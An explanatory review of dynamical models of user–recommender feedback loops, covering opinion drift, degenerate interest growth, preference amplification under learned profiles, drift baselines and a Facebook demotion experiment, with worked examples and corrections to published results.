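# Dynamical models of feedback loops between one user and a recommending or advising system

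## What does it mean for a system and its user to change each other?

A recommender system is software that chooses which articles, videos or products to show a person, usually by predicting what that person will click on, watch or buy. A chatbot that gives advice does something similar. These systems adapt to their users, and users adapt to what they see and read. Together, these changes form a feedback loop in which an output shifts the user's interests or beliefs, the user then reacts differently, and the new reaction alters the next output. Mathematical models of this loop represent the user with a few numbers and use a formula to update them at each step.

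### A reader and a news feed

One of the simplest such models comes from Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*. It has one reader and one news aggregator, a site that collects articles from many outlets. The reader holds an opinion on a single issue, say immigration, somewhere between −1 (wholly against) and +1 (wholly in favour). Every article takes one side, −1 or +1. At each step the site shows one article, and the opinion moves according to

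opinion(t+1) = α · prejudice + β · opinion(t) + γ · article(t)

where the three weights add up to 1 and the prejudice is the reader's opinion at the start, which keeps its pull for good.

In this example, a reader's opinion starts at 0.30, with α = γ = 0.15 and β = 0.70, values that Rossi and colleagues use in their simulations. One favourable article moves the opinion to 0.405, and a second moves it to about 0.48. The chance of a click is ½ + ½ · opinion · article, so after the first article it rises from 65% to 70% for a favourable article and drops from 35% to 30% for a hostile one. The site counts the clicks on each side. It begins with one article from each, then shows the side with the higher click rate 95% of the time and the other side 5% of the time.

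Every model of this kind has the same parts. The opinion is the *user state*, the numbers that represent the user's interests, preferences, opinion or belief at a given step. The article is the system's *output*, and the click or lack of one is the user's *reaction*. The formula is the *update rule*, which gives the next user state from the present one and the latest output. The site's way of choosing articles is its *policy*. The 5% of articles from the less popular side are *exploration*, which means output other than the current best guess that lets the site keep learning about the reader. Outputs change the user and reactions change later outputs, so the system and user form a *closed loop*.

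Rossi and colleagues deliberately designed this model so that a headline moves the reader's opinion whether or not the reader clicks. The reader gives headlines from both sides equal weight, and a preference for agreeable news affects only what the reader clicks. If the site ignored the clicks and chose each article by coin toss, that preference would not affect the reader's opinion.

### The usual assumption of a fixed user

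Much of recommender engineering models how the system changes but not how the user does. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that standard methods represent each user's taste as a set of numbers, updating the estimate as data comes in but implicitly treating the taste itself as fixed. These methods still involve some feedback, since today's recommendations determine what the system can observe tomorrow. Dean and colleagues nevertheless leave such models out of their survey because the user's internal state doesn't change. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, make the same complaint about several simulation studies of biased ratings, that the loop "is not closed".

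In a small example from Dean and colleagues, a viewer's attention span halves at every step and then increases by the quality of the video just shown. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. This is a closed loop because each video affects later watch times, which the system learns from. If the attention span were constant, the system could still learn from watch times, but no video would have a lasting effect on the viewer.

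Research on other kinds of systems also often assumes that people's preferences are fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, find this assumption in most earlier work on generative models that developers retrain on the outputs users liked best. They instead model preferences that drift towards the model's average output. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a parallel point about reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward. The reward function encodes what people want, and it is normally defined so that the system's actions cannot change it.

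Treating the user as fixed may be a fair approximation if the effects of each output fade. Whether they fade depends on the update rule, and a one-line model is enough to show how.

### One line, three cases

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, work through the case of a system that shows the same item over and over. Let x be the user's interest in that item, and let

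x(t+1) = (1 + k) · x(t) + b

Here b is the part of the change in interest that is the same at every showing, and k is the feedback, the extent to which current interest adds to or subtracts from the next change.

A *fixed point* is a state that the loop leaves unchanged. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives x* = −b/k, provided k is not zero. The distance between the user and this point gets multiplied by (1 + k) at every step, so that

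x(t) = x* + (1 + k)^t · (x(0) − x*)

A fixed point is *stable* if small departures from it stay small, and *attracting* if they shrink to zero. The state *converges* when it approaches a single value. In the one-line model, the state converges from any start when 1 + k is between −1 and 1.

Suppose a user starts at x = 1 and each showing pushes by b = 0.1.

| Feedback k | Fixed point | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
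|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 2, attracting | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.92 |
| 0 | none | 1.10 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.05 | −2, unstable | 1.15 | 2.89 | 32.4 |

After one step the three users are hard to tell apart. After fifty, the user with negative feedback has nearly settled at 2, the user with no feedback has moved steadily to 6, and the user with positive feedback is past 32 and accelerating. The size of each push matters less than the sign of the feedback. If the push is doubled to 0.2 under negative feedback, the user reaches 3.77 after fifty steps and never passes 4. If it is halved to 0.05 under positive feedback, the user still reaches 21.9 and keeps rising without limit. A study that follows people for only a few steps could easily measure the push well but fail to detect the sign of the feedback.

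The sign of k also determines whether differences between users shrink or grow. Suppose a second user starts at −3, with the push again set to 0.1. With k = −0.05, this user is at 1.62 after fifty steps, close to the first user's 1.92, so the effect of the starting point has almost disappeared. With k = 0.05, the second user starts below the unstable fixed point and moves in the opposite direction from the first, reaching −13.5 after fifty steps.

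Negative feedback can also be too strong. When k is between −1 and −2, the interest overshoots its fixed point at every step but gets closer each time. At exactly −2 it swings between two values forever, and below −2 the swings widen. Jiang and colleagues call unlimited departure from the starting interest *degeneracy*, and they prove that it also arises under much looser, random update rules. Nonlinear update rules can also converge. If each step shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed proportion, the rule is called a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point, which every starting state approaches. Jiang and colleagues concede that checking this condition on real people is almost always impossible, since nobody knows the true rule.

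The news reader is a case of the one-line model. While the favourable side leads in clicks, the average article has position 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The average opinion then follows the model with k = −0.30 and b = 0.15 · 0.30 + 0.15 · 0.90 = 0.18, so the fixed point is 0.60. Old opinions fade and the prejudice keeps pulling, so the feedback is negative and the opinion settles. If the hostile side leads instead, b becomes −0.09 and the fixed point is −0.30.

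The same mildly favourable reader can therefore settle on either side of the issue. Both outcomes sustain themselves, because the reader clicks more on favourable articles when their opinion is above zero and more on hostile ones when it is below. This is *lock-in*, where the loop keeps the user in a state despite later content. At 0.60, an occasional hostile article lowers the opinion slightly but doesn't move the reader out of that state. Lock-in takes time, though. In one simulation by Rossi and colleagues, hostile articles dominate the early steps, but favourable ones end up in the majority.

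When the system's state can also change, neither the system nor the user changes at a fixed point. Wei and colleagues define equilibrium this way, as a pair of model and user preferences that the next round leaves unchanged. When the model is retrained only on outputs that users picked, their system has one such equilibrium for every item, in which the model produces only that item and the user's preference matches it. An item with a large enough head start takes over, which they call "winner lock-in". Mixing enough outside data into each round leaves only one equilibrium, and the system converges to it from any starting point.

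### Echo chamber and filter bubble

The popular terms *echo chamber* and *filter bubble* describe different halves of the loop. Following Jiang and colleagues, *echo chamber* here means the reinforcement of a user's interest or opinion by repeated exposure, and *filter bubble* means the narrowing of what the system shows, whether or not the user changes. Either can occur alone. A system that shows one item forever cannot narrow its selection further, so any change in x in the one-line model is purely an echo chamber effect. A system that works out an unchanging user's favourite topic and then shows nothing else produces only a filter bubble. The news site produces both effects, as its selection goes from an even split to 95/5 while the reader moves from 0.30 to 0.60. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, a recommender that picked items at random never narrowed its selection, but the user's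 interests still drifted, though slowly.

Social scientists mostly use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" in other senses. In the Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, an echo chamber is an enclosed media space that magnifies messages and shields them from rebuttal, and a filter bubble is an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the user. By this definition, nobody can identify an echo chamber from a single platform, because the same person may also watch the evening news. The review reports estimates that 6 to 8% of the British public are in partisan news echo chambers, and finds no support for the filter bubble hypothesis.

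This evidence covers the range of people's news sources, so it is of little use for judging whether a feed strengthens an interest its user already has, which can happen even to someone with varied sources. The findings also depend a good deal on definitions and methods. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 studies and found that studies of links between like-minded users tend to support the echo chamber hypothesis, while surveys and studies of wider media exposure tend to challenge it. They note that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, and they use "echo chamber" for both.

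### Drift, measured from where?

*Drift* is the distance between the user's current state and a stated reference. Jiang and colleagues use the initial state, the obvious choice. But people also change their minds without a recommender, so another candidate is the state the user would have reached with no system. That state can't be observed, so a common substitute is the state the user reaches under random output, which Rossi and colleagues use.

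The choice of baseline can change whether one reader counts as having drifted further than another. Measured from the initial opinion of 0.30, the reader who ends at 0.60 has drifted by 0.30 and the one who ends at −0.30 has drifted by 0.60. Random news is also an influence. In this model, its even mix of articles pulls the reader towards the middle, so the average opinion settles at 0.15. Measured from that value, both readers have drifted by 0.45.

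*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a recommender's score can depend on which of a user's preferences are used to judge it. The paper ran two policies on simulated users, one that planned ahead and one that did not, and valued the items those users chose. Judged by the preferences users held when choosing, the policy that planned ahead scored higher, 7.49 to 5.71. It scored lower when judged by users' initial preferences (−0.08 to 1.99) and by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations (−1.09 to 2.01). Carroll and colleagues suggest that the ideal comparison would be with a user who could survey all available content and fully control how their own preferences developed, but since no such user exists, they use random recommendations instead. They designed the simulation so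 that a policy could gain by shifting users' preferences, so the figures illustrate how the choice of preferences affects the score but do not measure the size of the effect on real platforms. They also warn against treating initial preferences as an ideal, since a system that minimised drift from them would try to stop people from changing at all.

The same problem arises in a related debate about how far platforms amplify certain content. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, hold that no baseline is universally correct or neutral, whether it is a chronological feed, random items or an earlier version of the algorithm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* adds that a baseline may already contain the system's past influence. In its simulation of a hundred otherwise identical accounts, the ranking favoured some for fifty rounds,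 and these gained followers. A later comparison with a chronological feed of followed accounts found little amplification, and under a weak continuing boost the favoured accounts even seemed to be at a disadvantage. Both pieces are about who sees which content, but measuring changes in a user's state raises the same problem. In the one-line model with k = 0, an observer who starts measuring at step 40 records a drift of 1 by step 50, although the user has moved by 5 since the beginning.

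### Different states, different policies

The models share this structure but differ in how they represent the user's state. It may be an interest in each item, as in Jiang and colleagues, or a direction of taste in a space of features, as in Carroll and colleagues and in Wei and colleagues. Davidson and Ye use an opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, like the news model, and *Constructive Alignment* tracks both preferences and beliefs. An opinion on a bounded scale cannot grow forever, so reaching an end of the scale is the equivalent of growing to infinity in an unbounded model. A belief, unlike a taste, can be false, so drift in beliefs can be judged against an outside standard that models of preference lack.

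Policies differ in how far they look ahead. A *myopic* policy maximises only the next reaction, while a *long-horizon* policy maximises the sum of reactions over many steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that this gives a long-horizon policy an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The news site only compares click rates, without planning ahead, but this is enough to move a reader from 0.30 to 0.60.

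## When does a user's interest grow without limit?

In the one-line model, interest grows without limit whenever the feedback is positive, but that model leaves out clicks and chance. Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind included both in a second model and proved that interest can still grow without limit. Later authors have built on this result and criticized it, and parts of it need correcting.

### A score that feeds on clicks

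The user has an interest score x for each item, where an item can be a single video or a whole category. The score can be any number, and the user clicks on the item with probability

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, gives 50% at x = 0, 73% at x = 1 and 99.3% at x = 5. Each item has its own δ. A click raises the item's score by δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. If the system doesn't show an item, its score stays the same. Interest in one item never affects interest in another, unlike in models where the system learns a profile of the user from similar items.

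Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

average step = δ · P(click) − δ · P(no click) = δ · tanh(x/2)

The function tanh(x) lies between −1 and 1 and has the same sign as x. If δ is positive, a score above zero tends to rise and a score below zero tends to fall. A user who mildly dislikes an item therefore tends to dislike it more and more if the system keeps showing it.

### Leaving, and leaving for good

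Jiang and colleagues measure how far a user's interest scores have drifted from their initial values by taking the square root of the summed squared changes over all items. Interests are *weakly degenerate* if this distance is certain to exceed every bound at some time, and *strongly degenerate* if it tends to infinity, so that it eventually stays above every bound. So one item out of a hundred is enough to make interests degenerate if its score drifts without limit.

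The theorem on weak degeneracy applies to a single item that the system shows forever. It requires a threshold score. From any score at or above the threshold, the next step must have some chance of going up, and from any score at or below it, some chance of going down. These chances must also change continuously with the score. The theorem places almost no other restrictions on the update rule.

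The proof shows that the score has repeated chances to leave any bounded interval. Take an interval from −B to B, with the threshold at zero. By continuity, there is a small number ε such that a score in the upper half has at least probability ε of rising by at least ε, and likewise for falling in the lower half. About B/ε such steps in a row carry the score out of the interval. If that takes n steps, each block of n steps that starts inside has at least probability ε^n, which may be tiny, of carrying the score out. The probability of still being inside after K blocks is therefore at most (1 − ε^n)^K, which shrinks to zero as K grows. The argument works for every B, but it gives no useful estimate of the time needed and doesn't rule out the score returning.

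Strong degeneracy needs two more conditions. No step may be larger than some fixed size, and far from zero the average step must point outwards and exceed some fixed ε. The score then tends to plus or minus infinity. To prove this, Jiang and colleagues split the path into the sum of the average steps and the sum of the actual steps' deviations from them. Because the steps are bounded, the deviations average out to zero in the long run, while each average step far from zero moves the score outwards by at least ε. A score that stays far from zero must therefore keep moving away from it. Once the score is far enough out, it has a better than even chance of never returning to the middle. If it does return, the first theorem guarantees that it will leave again and have another such chance, so the probability that it returns infinitely often is zero.

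Probability theorists similarly distinguish *recurrent* processes, which are certain to return to a state they have left, from *transient* ones, which may never return. Tudor (2025) collects tests for telling them apart when a process moves on the non-negative whole numbers, in *A Transience Criterion for Uniformly Bounded Markov Chains*. The process is recurrent if the average step is zero or negative from some point on, and transient if steps are bounded and the average step stays above a positive constant.

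The bound on steps is essential. In one of Tudor's examples, a process at i jumps to 3i half the time and back to zero the other half. Its average step is i/2, which grows without limit as i does, yet the process keeps returning to zero. The fixed ε matters less, because a process can still escape permanently when its average step shrinks towards zero, if it shrinks slowly enough. For a walk with steps of +1 and −1, an average step of 1/(i + 1) is enough, but half of that is not.

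### Degenerate without running away

Only strong degeneracy is a sign of lock-in, because a weakly degenerate score can keep returning to its usual range. In the one-line model with k = −0.05 and b = 0.1, interest settles at 2. If we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every step, the noise can always push the score either way, so the conditions of the first theorem hold and the score is weakly degenerate. Yet it spends 99.7% of its time between about 1 and 3. Its largest departure from 2 is about 1.5 in the first million steps and about 1.9 in the first billion. The score eventually passes every bound, but it always comes back, so the user is not locked in.

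In the paper's main simulation, the second theorem doesn't apply to about half of the items, although Jiang and colleagues write that it sends every item's score to plus or minus infinity. They draw each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half of the items have a negative δ. For those items, a click lowers interest and a showing without a click raises it, and the average step is back towards zero. These items are only weakly degenerate. With δ = −0.01, the score eventually fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and it takes more than 10²³ showings on average to reach 1.

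A negative δ is a crude model of boredom, which *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes as a negative feedback loop. Half of the items have a positive δ, and the user's interest in those grows without limit if the system keeps showing them.

### From mild interest to certain clicks

When the score x is close to zero, tanh(x/2) is about x/2, so each showing multiplies the average score by about 1 + δ/2. This matches the one-line model with k = δ/2 and b = 0. For δ = 0.01 the factor is 1.005, and interest doubles about every 139 showings. Once the user clicks almost every time, growth becomes roughly linear, at about 0.01 per showing. The table shows the growth of a score that starts at 0.5, ignoring random variation.

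| Showings | Score, δ = 0.01 | Click rate | Score, δ = −0.01 | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 62% | 0.50 | 62% |
| 139 | 0.97 | 73% | 0.25 | 56% |
| 500 | 3.7 | 98% | 0.04 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 48.6 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 50% |

In this model, luck matters mainly when the score is near zero. With δ = 0.01, a score that starts at 0.1 has about an 84% chance of rising without limit and a 16% chance of falling without limit. From 0.3, the chance of rising is 99.9%. At 0.5, the user still ignores 38% of showings, but the upward trend is effectively locked in, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that the score ever falls back to zero.

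A user's interest can also grow without limit when the user becomes harder to please. Jiang and colleagues consider an interest that rises whenever it is above a threshold and falls otherwise, while the threshold also moves. If the threshold never moves further in a step than the interest does, an interest that is above the threshold stays above it and keeps rising. It goes to infinity as long as its steps have an infinite sum.

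### Five policies and a hundred items

How fast a user's interests drift depends on the system's policy. Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that showed a user 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and averaged the speed of drift over 30 runs. Initial scores were random numbers between −1 and 1. The table lists the five policies from fastest drift to slowest.

| Policy | How it picks the five items |
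|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | The largest values of δ |
| Oracle | The highest current scores, which it knows exactly |
| Thompson sampling | The highest of a set of random guesses at each item's click rate, drawn from what past clicks make plausible |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Items it has never shown, then the highest click rates, with a bonus for items with few showings |
| Random | Five items at random |

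Under every policy except random selection, the items shown and the items with the highest scores soon narrowed to five. In the plots in the conference version of Jiang and colleagues' paper, scores reach around 40 or 50 under Oracle, Thompson sampling and UCB, but stay within about 3 of zero under random selection.

The simulation's settings explain most of these gaps. In the long run, the score of a runaway item changes by about δ each time the item is shown. The Optimal Oracle shows five items with δ close to 0.01 at every step, for a total drift of roughly 0.021 per step. The Oracle keeps showing five items that started with high scores and have a positive δ of any size. Their δ is only about half as large on average, so the drift is roughly 0.013 per step. Random selection shows each item about once in 20 steps, or 250 times over the run, and its long-run drift is only about 0.002 per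 step.

The name "Optimal Oracle" is misleading because the policy does not maximise long-term clicks, although Jiang and colleagues write that it maximises both clicks and drift. It ignores current scores, so some of its five items will usually start well below zero and sink further with each showing, until the user never clicks on them. The paper's plots show scores moving far from zero in both directions under this policy. To maximise clicks, a policy would have to consider both δ and the current score.

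Jiang and colleagues also tested a system with less accurate knowledge of the user, by adding random noise to the Oracle's ranking over 20,000 steps. Some noise sped up the drift, but more noise slowed it down again. Without noise, the Oracle keeps showing items that ranked near the top at the start. Noise makes the Oracle show other items too, including some with a larger δ, and once their scores have risen they stay at the top. With too much noise, the system shows so many different items that no item's score grows quickly. Exploration can therefore speed up a runaway loop if it leads the system to the items whose scores grow fastest.

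### How fast must the pool grow?

If interest grows without limit because the system repeats the same items, adding new items might stop it. A large but fixed pool only delays the growth, and only under some policies. With 10,000 items, UCB uses its first 2,000 steps to show each item once. Under random selection, the long-run drift falls with the square root of the pool size. But both oracles drifted faster with a larger pool. The Optimal Oracle did so because a larger pool contains more items with δ close to the maximum.

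Jiang and colleagues argue that the pool must grow at least in proportion to time. Total showings rise in proportion to time, so if the pool grows more slowly, average showings per item rise without limit. They conclude that at least one item must appear infinitely often, which doesn't quite follow. Suppose a system shows one item per step, receives its k-th item at step k², and shows only that item until the next one arrives. The k-th item then appears 2k + 1 times and never again. It does follow that no fixed cap on showings can hold for all items. The largest drift among the items can therefore grow without limit, so their conclusion about degeneracy still holds.

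The simulation ran for 10,000 steps, with a pool of 100 + 5 · t^η items at step t and η set to 0, 0.5 or 1. The user's interest kept drifting under both oracles at every growth rate, since new items don't help if the policy keeps showing the old ones. Under Thompson sampling, the drift stopped only at η = 1. Under random selection and UCB, it seemed to stop at η = 0.5, although the UCB curve still tilted slightly upward.

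For random selection, at least, the loop appears to stop only because the run is short. With η = 0.5, each original item appears only about 128 times in 10,000 steps, which is less than one doubling time even for the largest δ. That number grows roughly with the square root of time, so in a much longer run, interest in the items with a positive δ would still grow without limit. With η = 1, the number grows only logarithmically, to about 6 showings after 10,000 steps and 11 after a million, which is slow enough to stop the loop for practical purposes.

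### Noisy interest and lost interest

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, keep the pool fixed and change the user instead. They draw a new δ between 0 and 0.01 at every step. Because δ is never negative, the user's interest in any item that the system keeps showing will grow without limit unless something else stops it.

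In one version of their model, a random amount between −w and w shifts the user's interest each time the user decides whether to click. They prove that such noise never stops the loop, however large w is, provided the system eventually settles on the same items. The click curve is symmetric around zero, so noise that averages out leaves the click rate above 50% whenever the underlying interest is above zero. The average step is still away from zero, but smaller. At their average δ of 0.005, an interest near zero doubles about every 277 showings without noise and about every 1,390 with w = 10. In their simulations of 2,000 steps, interest grew more slowly with more noise but never stopped growing.

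In the other version, users sometimes lose interest, perhaps because they have had enough or because something else has caught their attention. With probability q at each step, the score falls back towards a starting value, and only a share s of the current score survives. On average, the score can then exceed that starting value by at most

average δ · (1 / ((1 − s) · q) − 1)

Suppose users lose their interest completely (s = 0) and the starting value is zero. With an average δ of 0.005, one restart per hundred steps keeps the average score below 0.5, a click rate of 62%. One restart per thousand steps allows an average of up to 5, a click rate of 99%. Restarts always limit the average, but if they are rare, the limit may be too high to change the user's behavior much. The bound held in simulations with all four policies that Khritankov and Pilkevich tried, including Thompson sampling and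 random selection.

Restarts turn strong degeneracy into weak degeneracy. Given enough time, a score can still climb to any height between restarts, but it keeps coming back down. As in Tudor's example of the process that triples or returns to zero, a higher score has further to fall, so the size of steps has no fixed bound. Restarts therefore offer a way out of the loop without new items. Whether real users leave the loop this way depends on q and s, which Khritankov and Pilkevich leave for others to estimate.

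Later work has mostly moved away from the single user. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes a system that retrains on data its own predictions have altered. The model's state is a probability distribution, for example of the system's errors, and the paper gives conditions under which the distribution collapses to a single point or spreads out without limit. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) includes confirmation bias and users' influence on one another.

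### Is unlimited interest plausible?

The original work offers little evidence from real data. In the conference version, Jiang and colleagues report testing their models on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings in which an earlier study had found that recommendations narrowed over time. The results were inconclusive because they depended on which measure stood in for the user's interest, which drives ratings and clicks but can't be observed directly.

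Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, consider unbounded interest in one type of content implausible and take this as a reason to doubt the update rule that predicts it. They base their own rules on findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar, and prove that under these rules preferences stay bounded whatever the system shows.

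The objection is partly a matter of scale. Scores of 5 and 50 lead to nearly the same behaviour, and Jiang and colleagues point out that their theorems carry over to a bounded scale, where interest approaches one end instead of growing without limit. On the scale of click rates, the model predicts a user who clicks on nearly every showing of certain items and never tires of them. Curmei and colleagues doubt this version too, because they think a model in which users end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time is unlikely to match real observations. The model reaches that state because interest never fades between showings and every click adds as much as the one before. With δ = 0.01 and a starting score of 0.5, the click rate passes 99% after only about 600 showings, so a test on real users wouldn't need a huge number of showings.

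## Does the loop settle when the system learns a profile of the user?

Jiang and colleagues give every item its own interest score, but most recommenders describe items by shared features and learn a single profile of the user, which they use to predict reactions even to items the user has never seen. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) paired such a system with a user whose tastes shift and asked whether the two ever settle.

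### A user who outruns every prediction

Each item is a fixed list of d numbers, x, which might describe a film's genre or length. The profile u is also a list of d numbers, and the item's score is u·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. The system predicts a like with probability σ(u·x), where σ is the sigmoid curve from the previous model. It draws the next item at random by the *softmax* rule, which makes the chance of showing x proportional to e^(β·u·x). Every item has the same chance if β is zero, while the system almost always shows the item with the highest score if β is very large.

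After each reaction, the system corrects the profile by gradient descent, a small step in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A like moves the profile towards the item and the lack of one moves it away, and the step is larger if the reaction was unexpected. On average,

u(t+1) = u(t) + η · Σ P(show x) · (actual chance of a like − predicted chance) · x

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over all items. If the user's tastes matched some fixed profile, the difference in brackets would vanish once the system had learned it. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that it never does. For an item with score s,

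actual chance − predicted chance = γ · (1 − σ(|s|)) · r(s), with r(z) = K · z · e^(−z²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity, and K ≈ 2.33 makes the drift function r peak at 1. The middle factor is the room left before certainty. The user therefore likes items with positive scores more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores less. At high scores r fades, on the reasoning that people with a firm opinion have little left to change. With γ = 0.5:

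| Score | Predicted chance of a like | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Kalimeris and colleagues call this a slight tendency, but at a score of 0.5 it amounts to 17 percentage points.

### Longer at every step

A blank profile, u = 0, is a fixed point because every item then scores zero, the user likes each item half the time, and the predictions are right. It is the only fixed point if the items vary in all d dimensions, because then no other profile gives every item a score of zero.

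From any other start, the profile gets longer at every step. The difference between actual and predicted chance has the same sign as the score, so each item's contribution to the update is c · (u·x) · x for some positive c. The squared length of the profile then changes by

2 · Σ c · (u·x)² + (length of the whole step)²

which is always positive. So zero cannot be attracting. Facebook's own summary of the work, by Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, goes too far when it reports that no fixed point exists.

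A length can increase at every step without going to infinity, just as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never passes 1. The proof covers any sequence of learning rates, including one that halves at every step, for which the steps have a finite sum and the profile converges. If the learning rate is constant, the length goes to infinity, because a profile that stayed within some bound, and no shorter than at the start, would gain at least a fixed minimum length at every step and eventually pass the bound.

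Kalimeris and colleagues leave the speed of this growth open. The simplest case, with one item and one feature (x = 1), gives an idea of it. The update becomes

u(t+1) − u(t) = C · u · e^(−u²) / (1 + e^u), with C = η · γ · K

For large u, this is close to the differential equation du/dt = C · u · e^(−u²−u). Moving all the u terms to one side and integrating gives, to leading order,

e^(u² + u) / (2u²) ≈ C · t

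Taking logarithms turns the left side into u² plus smaller terms, so u grows only about as fast as √(log t). The table shows how a profile that starts at 0.5 changes over time, with γ = 0.5 and η = 1.

| Steps | Profile u | √(log t) | Predicted chance of a like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 81% |
| 100 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 2.63 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.69 | 3.72 | 98% |

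The first ten steps cover almost a third of the distance that a million steps cover. A different drift function could not speed this up much. Even if the user liked the item every time, the difference would only be 1/(1 + e^u), so the profile would grow like log t. In the model with independent items, however, interest eventually grows in proportion to t.

### How much does the assumption decide?

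The growth at every step follows directly from the assumption that users are keener than predicted. The shape of r affects only the speed. If users are instead slightly less keen than predicted, then with a small enough learning rate every step shortens the profile and zero becomes attracting. The sign of the difference between actual and predicted keenness plays the same role as the sign of k in the one-line model. Kalimeris and colleagues do not measure whether this difference is positive for real users.

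Oddly, the assumption also makes the user's actual tastes depend only on u, the system's estimate. If an engineer reset the profile to zero, the user would immediately have a 50% chance of liking any item. What the system shows the user affects those tastes only by changing the estimate.

Another of the paper's results needs correcting because its proof works only if there are exactly as many items as features, and real catalogues have far more items. The result is that when the system rescales the items' features to be uncorrelated and equally spread, each item's score keeps its sign and grows in size. This would permanently split the catalogue into things the user likes and things the user doesn't. Three items at angles of 120 degrees in a plane give a counterexample. Suppose the profile points roughly towards the second item, and the first has a small positive score. The system mostly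 shows the second item, and the profile turns towards it. With β = η = 1 and γ = 0.5, the first item's score can fall from 0.071 to 0.055 in one step, and it later drops below zero.

### From borderline items to rare ones

Kalimeris and colleagues ran simulations with 100,000 artificial items over 200 steps, and with real films and songs over 750 steps. For the real items, they derived features and starting profiles from the ratings of the 50 most active users in each dataset, but still simulated the reactions. The profile lengthened in every case. The average chance of a like moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for the rest. The system also came to concentrate on the 5% of items most similar to the starting profile, and did so faster with a larger β. This narrowing was less robust than the growth of the profile. It was weaker and varied a lot with the starting profile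 when the system learned from 30 individual reactions per step instead of the exact average.

In another simulation, about 99% of items had fifteen features spread between −1 and 0.8. The rest, which represented problematic content, had all fifteen between 0.8 and 1. The user's profile started with only positive entries, so the rare items suited this user best. The system showed them more and more often, even after the researchers cut their share of the catalogue to 0.1%. Ordinary items that resembled the profile acted as a "bridge" to the rare ones. Kalimeris and colleagues suggest that borderline items on a real platform could lead users to worse content in the same way.

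The bridge works because ordinary items do most to lengthen the profile, and the softmax rule shows rare items more often as the profile lengthens. Suppose β = 1 and all fifteen entries of the profile are 0.15. A rare item then scores about 2, where the user's response barely exceeds the prediction, so showing it hardly changes the profile. An ordinary item with a score of 0.5 changes it far more. If rare items make up 0.1% of the catalogue, they account for 0.9% of what the system shows when the entries are 0.15, 7% when they are 0.3, and 80% when they are 0.6. Removing most of the rare items delays this rise but doesn't prevent it.

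### Slower learning and demotion

One remedy Kalimeris and colleagues propose is to make the system learn more slowly. They tried learning rates that fell over time and one that was lower for larger entries of the profile. All of them reduced both the reinforcement and the narrowing. In the one-item example, with a rate of 1 for the first 20 steps, ½ for the next 20, ⅓ for the next 20 and so on, the profile reaches about 2.35 after a million steps instead of 3.69. The predicted chance of a like is still 91%, because most of the growth happens early.

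A more basic reason to doubt this remedy is that it slows the user's drift through an assumption of the model, which defines the user's tastes by the system's estimate. If the system stopped learning, the user's tastes would therefore stop changing too. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, the user's interest could still grow without limit if the system stopped learning and kept showing the same items.

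The other remedy is demotion, which means lowering the scores of certain content for certain users. Kalimeris and colleagues tested it for three weeks on Facebook's video recommender. They used a classifier to find videos likely to contain borderline nudity, which the platform allows, and selected users for whom such videos made up over 25% of what they saw, averaged over a week. The treatment and control groups each had 37,000 users. For the treatment group, they multiplied the scores of these videos by 0.1. Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at first, but the treatment group then saw progressively less. That group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

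The treatment was to show people fewer of these videos, so the fall in exposure isn't evidence about their tastes. The widening gap between the groups might mean that users were losing interest, but a system that receives fewer reactions to such videos may also rank them lower for a user whose tastes haven't changed. To detect a change in preferences, the researchers would have had to show both groups the same borderline videos afterwards and compare the reactions.

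The rise in interactions does not quite fit the theory. If these users liked high-scoring videos more than the system predicted, demoting those videos should have reduced interactions. The system may instead have overestimated the appeal of borderline videos, at least as measured by likes and comments, although a production system may also rank videos by other criteria.

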